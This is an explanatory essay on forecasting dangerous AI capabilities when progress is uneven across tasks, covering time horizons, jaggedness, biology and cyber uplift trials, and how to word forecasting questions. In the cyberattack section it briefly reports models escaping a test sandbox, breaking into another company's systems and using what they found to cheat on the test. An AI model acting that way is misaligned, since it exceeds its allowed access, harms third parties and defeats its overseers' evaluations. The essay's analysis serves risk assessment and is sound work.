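# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities when progress is uneven across tasks

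## Why uneven progress makes dangerous capabilities hard to forecast

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating when an AI system will be able to do something that could cause severe harm, such as run a cyberattack from start to finish or help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers and governments can use these estimates to decide which safeguards to build, and by when. Forecasting is difficult because AI systems improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, in a different pattern from human learners. An AI system's success at one task is therefore weaker evidence of how it will do at the next than a person's success would be.

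### Dangerous capabilities and the need for warning

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, whether a person misuses it or the system acts on its own. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that a skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment changes little for a person who has no centrifuges or fissile material, but it could matter more to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

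Three cases dominate the discussion. One is the cyberattack, where every step takes place on computers, so a model with the right tools can carry out the steps itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, found that leading models had a 50% success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Models can also cause harm without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

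Biological misuse requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as information, and a chatbot provides only the information. The usual worry is that a model will give someone with little training guidance that only an expert could give before.

The danger of automated AI research is indirect. A system that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the arrival of every other ability, including dangerous ones, and leave less time to respond. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

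Forecasts matter in all three cases because safeguards are slow to build. In 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services released a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a check made before a digital design becomes physical material. An update was due in August 2025, but according to CSIS it was still unfinished a year later. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe the same risk in software, where an unforeseen jump in automated vulnerability-finding could compromise power grids or banks before defences mature.

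A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stated safeguards, though companies word theirs differently. Safeguards would come too late if preparation began only when a model crossed the threshold, so a careful developer also sets an alert level, a lower and measurable score that triggers fuller testing or preparation. Much of the forecaster's work is estimating how long a model will take to get from the alert level to the threshold.

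### How evaluators measure capability

The cheapest way to measure AI capabilities is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some benchmarks consist of written questions, and others have a model use tools in a simulated computer network. Since each benchmark covers a narrow field, researchers also combine many of them into a general capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

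A score depends both on the model and on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out what the model can do through prompts, tools and computing budget. Much of that effort goes into the scaffold, software around the model that lets it use tools or split a task into parts. On SWE-bench, a public benchmark for software engineering, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. An evaluator who skips this work may conclude that a model lacks an ability that a patient attacker could bring out.

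Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Measuring it requires an experiment with people. In one by the UK institute, non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure, using either a frontier model or the internet alone. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes per failure, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.25 and the model group's would be 1.175, a success rate of 54%.

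A feasible protocol still has to be carried out. CSIS compares this result with a trial of 153 participants in a real laboratory, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it is a good reason not to assume that uplift on one step means uplift on the whole activity.

The time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators time skilled people on each task, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. Take an invented agent whose odds of success halve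 whenever the task doubles in length:

| Time a human expert needs | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Agent's chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This agent has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. METR fits curves of this general shape, called logistic curves, and estimates the steepness separately for each agent.

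A 2-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not cover all the work a person can do in two hours, because the measurements in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

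METR (2026) put the doubling time of the time horizon at 89 days for the period since 2024. At that pace, the time horizon doubles about 4.1 times a year (365 / 89) and grows about seventeenfold. A safeguard that arrives a year late would therefore have to work on systems with a much longer time horizon than its designers planned for.

However, a time horizon seventeen times longer does not mean seventeen times the ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. By May 2026, METR was also warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it lacked long enough tasks.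 In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added far longer and more open-ended tasks to the set.

### Jaggedness

Results can be very uneven even among tasks of similar length. METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depends on something about the tasks besides how long they take a person.

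Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for the unevenness of an AI system's strengths and weaknesses across tasks, compared with the human pattern. In 1988, before the term was in use, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning, which people find hard, takes relatively little computation, while perception, which people find effortless, takes a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

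The current term, "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. On a task that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer than those without. The tasks looked about equally hard to people, so the consultants had little way to tell which ones GPT-4 could handle.

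Jaggedness, which Morris and colleagues call "inherently anthropocentric", exists only relative to people. Humans have uneven skills too, and a model whose strengths and weaknesses matched those of the human population would count as smooth. Their jaggedness index measures the mismatch as a single number. The comparison matters because most ways of judging competence rely on the human pattern of skills. An examiner who licenses a doctor tests a sample of skills and trusts that the doctor has the others, because in people they usually occur together. There is much less reason to trust this with an AI model.

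In OpenAI's November study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI also estimated a 46% success rate for delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but a single figure like this hides such gaps and is a poor guide to either kind of work. The percentages also partly reflect what staff thought worth delegating, since staff chose which tasks to hand over, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix changed during the year.

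Training explains some of the unevenness. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for work such as picking a research direction, where success has no exact definition or takes a long time to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes rapid gains on checkable tasks and weaker performance on judgment in METR's November results. Musheno similarly argues that cyber capabilities have moved ahead of biological ones because cyberattacks happen entirely online and require skills that are easy to check and therefore easy to train.

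If each domain kept to its own steady trend, a forecaster could extrapolate them separately, even if their levels differed. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains outside software, at different absolute levels. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to overcome its own weak spots. Forecasting is harder when the forecaster has good data on general ability but little on the hazard itself, which is usually the case.

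### Two models with the same average

A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Two models take tests of five skills:

| Skill tested | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 70% | 90% |
| Finding information | 70% | 90% |
| Using tools | 70% | 90% |
| Correcting its own errors | 70% | 2% |
| Explaining results | 70% | 78% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **70%** |

Suppose a hazardous activity has four steps, which require the first four skills in order, and each score is the chance of completing the matching step. Model A completes the whole activity in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24% of attempts. Model B completes it in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.5%, so for practical purposes it cannot carry out the activity. Error correction is Model B's limiting step, the step whose low success rate most reduces the chance of completing the whole activity.

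If a new version of Model B corrects its errors 70% of the time, with no other change, its average rises from 70% to 84%, an unremarkable gain between two generations. But its success rate on the hazardous task rises from 1.5% to 51%. A forecaster who followed only the average would have seen steady progress and missed the dangerous capability.

The ranking also depends on who is using the model. If a skilled person takes over error correction and always gets it right, the original Model B succeeds 73% of the time and Model A only 34%. An evaluator who tested the models only on their own would rate Model A as more dangerous and miss that Model B is more dangerous in expert hands. These percentages illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of real success rates, because the steps in real activities are not independent and people can retry after a failure.

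General scores are still useful to forecasters. Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill, so a rise in a model's floor, the level it reaches across all tasks, makes such acts more likely. They add that a forecaster who tracks only the floor could be surprised by a spike above it. Forecasters should measure how well a general capability index predicts performance on a hazardous task. The part it leaves unpredicted is called the residual.

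A forecaster starts with the record of earlier forecasts and their errors, then states a question that events can settle and breaks the hazard into steps. The forecaster next checks how closely scores on those steps correlate with general scores, and how much transfer there is, meaning how much training a model on some tasks improves its performance on others it was not trained on. It is worth extrapolating a trend and setting a threshold that leaves time for the safeguards only after these steps.

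## What earlier forecasts got wrong, and in which direction

AI systems have usually reached a given test score sooner than forecasters expected. There is much less evidence on forecasts of practical effects, meaning what people manage to do with an AI system. The best-documented forecast of this kind erred in the opposite direction by overestimating how much AI would help people. Forecasters should therefore correct predicted scores and predicted practical effects differently, and trust the correction for practical effects less.

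### Two forecasts about biology

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. It asked when AI would reach certain abilities and how much each would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built this benchmark to measure how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own sub-fields.

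The typical survey forecast was more than five years too late. Most respondents thought AI would not match the best of five expert teams until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The timing mattered because respondents tied this result to a large increase in risk. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Their forecasts implied that this fivefold increase was years away, but AI was about to meet the condition for it.

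A model that can answer questions about experiments may still not help a beginner carry them out. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the randomised trial mentioned in the previous section to test this practical effect. As reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, and the companies' safety classifiers were switched off.

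Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stated goal for each task, but no protocols and no teacher. They could make as many attempts as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

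Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity specialists and 30 superforecasters (people whose earlier predictions were unusually accurate).

| Participants completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
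| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Roughly 12 of the 22 points of error came from overrating novices in general, and about 10 from overrating how much AI would help them. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 / 12). If the forecasters had known the true internet-only rate of 6.6% and kept the same multiplier, they would have predicted about 15% for the AI group instead of 27%.

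The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but their medians imply the smallest relative effect of AI, a factor of 1.33. People who know a procedure well may find it hard to imagine how a beginner fails at it. Seventeen virologists are too few to establish this, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

### What the trial rules out

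Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the main comparison. The trial team had planned for far higher success rates. At the observed rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The trial still contradicts the forecast in absolute terms. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in that group should have finished, but only four did. The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, while the trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The relative effect is less certain. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.25, so they may have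 been less wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's small chance of finishing.

The results for single tasks are based on more successes. The percentages below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the ratios from the trial paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
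| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The evidence is strongest for growing cells, because the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

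The study also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. Taken together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help, but that it was too small or too unevenly spread to show up in the number who finished.

### Why a model that beat virologists helped novices so little

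One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than reading instructions.

Another possible explanation is that the participants were poor at eliciting the models' capabilities. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language and supplied the relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask and then notice when the answer is wrong. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone does not seem to have been enough.

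A reanalysis from November 2026 points to a simpler cause: the models often gave bad advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which begins with selecting materials and a method, work that can be done entirely at a computer. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this selection step. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate after selection to 41%.

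Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all 60 had made the right choices at the computer and 41% of them had then succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it matters a lot for a forecast, because it shows how a model could double novices' success rate on one of the hardest tasks without improving their laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts.

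A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would be the proper test, but no group appears to have published one. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by a co-author of the trial, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted a median success rate with AI of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If the reanalysis is right about the cause, both predictions look too low.

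Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. In its post, METR accepts that trials with expert teams are needed, but warns that they will be considerably harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

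### What happened to the forecasts of risk

In the trial survey by Parry and colleagues, the panel's median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. Earlier forecasters had expected the risk to rise to 1.5% once AI matched the top virology team, which o3 had already done by the time of the survey.

The comparison is loose because the panels were not identical and the definition of an outbreak differed slightly. Even so, it is a reason for caution about forecasts of the form "if AI reaches this score, the risk will rise to that level". A score that looks alarming in advance may turn out to mean less once a model has achieved it and little has visibly changed. But the later panel may have been too relaxed about a real warning.

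The trial changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters reacted more strongly to a hypothetical positive result. When asked to suppose that a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

### The longer record on test scores

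The forecasting error on the VCT was large but not unusual. In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model at the time of the forecast scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so about four years of expected progress took less than one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%.

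Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress on other benchmarks but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures. They predicted 70.4%, and the best system reached 66.6%. Uneven progress makes such exceptions likely, and shifting every forecast upwards would have made this one less accurate.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 rewarded 169 superforecasters and subject experts for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, the QuALITY reading-comprehension test and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters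 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Superforecasters predicted AI scores less accurately than experts did but, judging by the medians, predicted the result of the laboratory trial more accurately. A general tendency to expect little change would explain both results, since it helps accuracy when an effect turns out small and hurts it badly when progress is fast. If so, a good forecasting record on one kind of question is weak evidence of skill on the other.

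More recent forecasts have a mixed record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found only one benchmark, of those it reviewed, where the median forecast for 2025 was badly wrong. That benchmark was Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, and the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

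Some respondents based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the benchmark seemed and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a high score would suggest an ability to carry out attacks and invite scrutiny. This second group confused what models can do with what companies will report. A properly stated forecasting question separates the two.

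Fast progress also makes tests obsolete sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. Once a model reaches the top of a test, its score can't show further improvement, so forecasters who relied on that test no longer have a trend to follow.

### Sudden gains and the dispute over emergent abilities

Forecasts are most likely to fail badly when a score stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether AI abilities really develop this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of the dozens of examples they collected, GPT-3 models failed almost completely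 at short addition and subtraction problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a problem has a ten-digit answer, that the model gets each digit right with the same probability, and that the scoring rule gives credit only if all ten are right:

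| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The ability in the top row improves steadily, but the score in the bottom row stays close to zero until the model is right about 80% of the time on each digit, and then it climbs quickly. An evaluator who gave the model in the 70% column 20 attempts would more likely than not see no successes, and might conclude that it had no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic results with a rule that gave partial credit, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

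Wei answered in a 2023 blog post that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, because a person who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. This argument is strong for dangerous capabilities, since an attack that fails at the last step may do no harm. The sharp rise in the bottom row can therefore reflect the danger correctly even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

Later work has not fully settled the question. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict from scale, because a forecaster must also predict how much probability the model will give to each wrong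 answer.

Forecasters can extrapolate better if they record partial progress as well as final success. In the laboratory trial, completion rates showed no benefit from AI, but the AI group was ahead on almost every step. A forecaster who sees only completion rates may not notice any progress until those rates are already rising steeply. Partial progress gives earlier warning, but it does not show when the remaining steps will become achievable.

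### How well the pattern holds outside biology

The evidence that benchmark scores arrive earlier than forecast is fairly good. It comes from several panels and a dozen or so benchmarks, though many of the same people and institutions recur. Only a few cases show practical effects arriving later than forecast, so it is too soon to conclude that scores always arrive early and practical effects late.

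Forecasts about self-driving cars are a familiar example of overly optimistic predictions. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous vehicles in commercial ride services by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that most of the company's rides would be in autonomous cars within five years. Neither happened, though the technology had partly arrived by 2025, when Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week. These forecasts came from companies with a commercial interest in the technology, and people remember spectacular failures better than unremarkable successes, so they are weak evidence of how often neutral forecasters make the same mistake.

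METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools collected forecasts before measuring the tools' effect. Economists and machine learning experts expected the tools to cut task time for the 16 experienced developers by almost 40%, but the developers took 19% longer with them. METR's follow-up work with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up, which suggests that the benefit came later than the experts expected.

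Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay on the pace of AI, show the same split. According to a two-year scorecard of the essay, models had met his expectations on benchmarks as of spring 2026, but AI revenue was well behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year. That example is weaker now, because Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

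That leaves two randomised trials with recorded forecasts, both using models from 2025, and only the novice trial concerned a dangerous capability. Comparing them with benchmarks is also not quite fair, because a benchmark forecast predicts the best score any model achieves when skilled people use it, whereas the trials measured a group's average performance. The first success will usually come well before the average improves. For misuse, a forecaster should care about unusually persistent or capable attackers, whose results could be closer to the benchmark than to the trial.

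Cyber capability only partly fits the pattern. The Cybench scores came earlier than forecast. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. The effects on completing a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical training. As in the laboratory, AI helped most in the early stages.

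But these results may understate what an attacker could do. Aguirre and colleagues left the companies' guardrails on, and half of the participants with AI had requests refused. They also tested models from 2025, and tested them as assistants to a person. An AI agent working alone, as in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, doesn't depend on a novice who may type the wrong question or misread the answer. Researchers have since shortened their estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, while forecasts of automated AI research have moved in both directions.

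CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI tools. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind. This rise came about a year after the early Cybench scores, whereas driverless cars took a decade to make a similar transition. In biology, a forecaster has some grounds for expecting a delay between a high score and a practical effect, because someone must still do the physical work. For cyberattacks, it would be unwise to count on such a delay when deciding how early to prepare safeguards.

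## Stating a question that can be settled and fixing how it is measured

Forecasts of test scores and forecasts of practical effects have tended to miss in opposite directions, so a forecaster has to decide which of the two a question is about before assigning a probability. "AI can help make a weapon" could mean either. People who count a correct textbook explanation as help will say it came true years ago, while those who want to see a novice succeed in a laboratory will say there is little sign of it so far.

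### Rewriting a vague question

A question can be settled if two judges who know all the facts would answer it the same way. Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts, recommends a similar check in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, called the Clairvoyance Test and based on an idea from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a person who sees the future could say definitively whether the event happened.

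Loose wording can make a question hard to settle even when the subject is simple. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly sells" or as a "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide.

The table shows the question about weapons rewritten in four stages, using the tasks from the 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices tried to produce a harmless virus.

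| Version | What two judges could still disagree about |
|---|---|
| 1. Can AI help make a biological weapon? | Who gets the help, with what, and how much help counts |
| 2. Will AI help novices do the laboratory work of making a virus by December 31, 2027? | What the novices could have done without AI, and whether one success is enough |
| 3. Will a trial published by that date find that novices with AI complete the work more often than novices with only the internet? | Which tasks count, and whether a lead of one percentage point does |
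| 4. In the first qualifying trial published by that date, will at least 25% of the AI group complete all three core tasks, with a 95% confidence interval for the lead over the internet-only group that lies wholly above zero? | Only what "qualifying" means |

Under the question's fine print, a qualifying trial repeats the tasks, the 39 sessions and the blind assessment of the 2025 trial. It randomly assigns at least 75 people with little laboratory experience to each group. The AI group uses models that were on sale to the public when the trial began, with safety classifiers switched off, and each person may spend up to $500 on them (an invented limit).

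A trial of ten people with one lucky success could also settle Version 3 while revealing almost nothing. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, calls this kind of flaw a "trivial pathway". The minimum group size prevents such a small trial from settling the question.

To test the wording, the forecaster can have two judges separately answer the question using invented results. Suppose 30% of the AI group and 20% of the internet group succeed, with 75 people in each. The AI group leads by 10 points, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about -4 to 24, so both judges should answer no. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work.

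Nobody may run a qualifying trial. If that counts as a no, the forecast is mostly about whether someone will pay for the research. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes deciding whether a question is meant to predict a particular source or the true answer. Here it is safest to ask two questions, one on whether a qualifying trial will appear and one on whether its result will meet the bar if it does. If a forecaster puts the first at 20% and the second at 50%, the combined probability of a yes is 10%. Readers who saw only the 10% would think the forecaster was confident that AI is of little use to novices, when the forecaster thinks the odds are even.

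Missing data is a common reason that carefully written questions fail. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the annulment rate for Metaculus questions at about 8%. They estimated a rate of about 4% for questions written by their own AI system, after an expert checked 100 of them. All three faulty questions the expert found relied on data that never became available, in one case because of a US government shutdown. A question should therefore name a second source in case the first stops publishing.

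Making a question more precise also makes it narrower. Version 4 would miss a model that greatly helped trained virologists but gave novices no help, a result that uneven progress makes likely. Metaculus advises question writers to cover a broad subject with several specific questions, and a forecaster of biological risk would want at least one about experts as well.

### Three kinds of evidence

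Question-and-answer tests are the cheapest evidence, and a developer can run them on every new model, but they measure only knowledge.

End-to-end simulated tasks have the model carry out a whole activity. One of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks has 32 milestones, so evaluators can record how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 for one long attempt at a cyber task. At that price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model, excluding staff time and building the tasks. METR makes six attempts at each task in its suite and needs at least one to two weeks to test a model.

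Human uplift trials come closest to measuring the hazard, but the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, more than 500 times as much as the cyber runs.

| Evidence | Cost | Delay | Closeness to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer test | Lowest | Short | Knowledge only |
| End-to-end simulated task | Thousands of dollars per model, once built | Weeks | Close for cyberattacks; in biology, covers only work done at a computer |
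| Human uplift trial | Up to millions of dollars | Months to more than a year | Closest, though with harmless stand-in tasks |

The question "Does AI help novices with virology?" would have resolved as yes on one study and no on another, because the two studies measured help differently. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above virologists' average of 22.1%. In the laboratory study, AI made no significant difference to how many novices finished the tasks.

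The size of a single result can be reported in several ways. On the computer tests, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, or a factor of about 3.4, while the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16. Anyone asking whether AI "quadruples" novices' success needs to specify which measure they mean.

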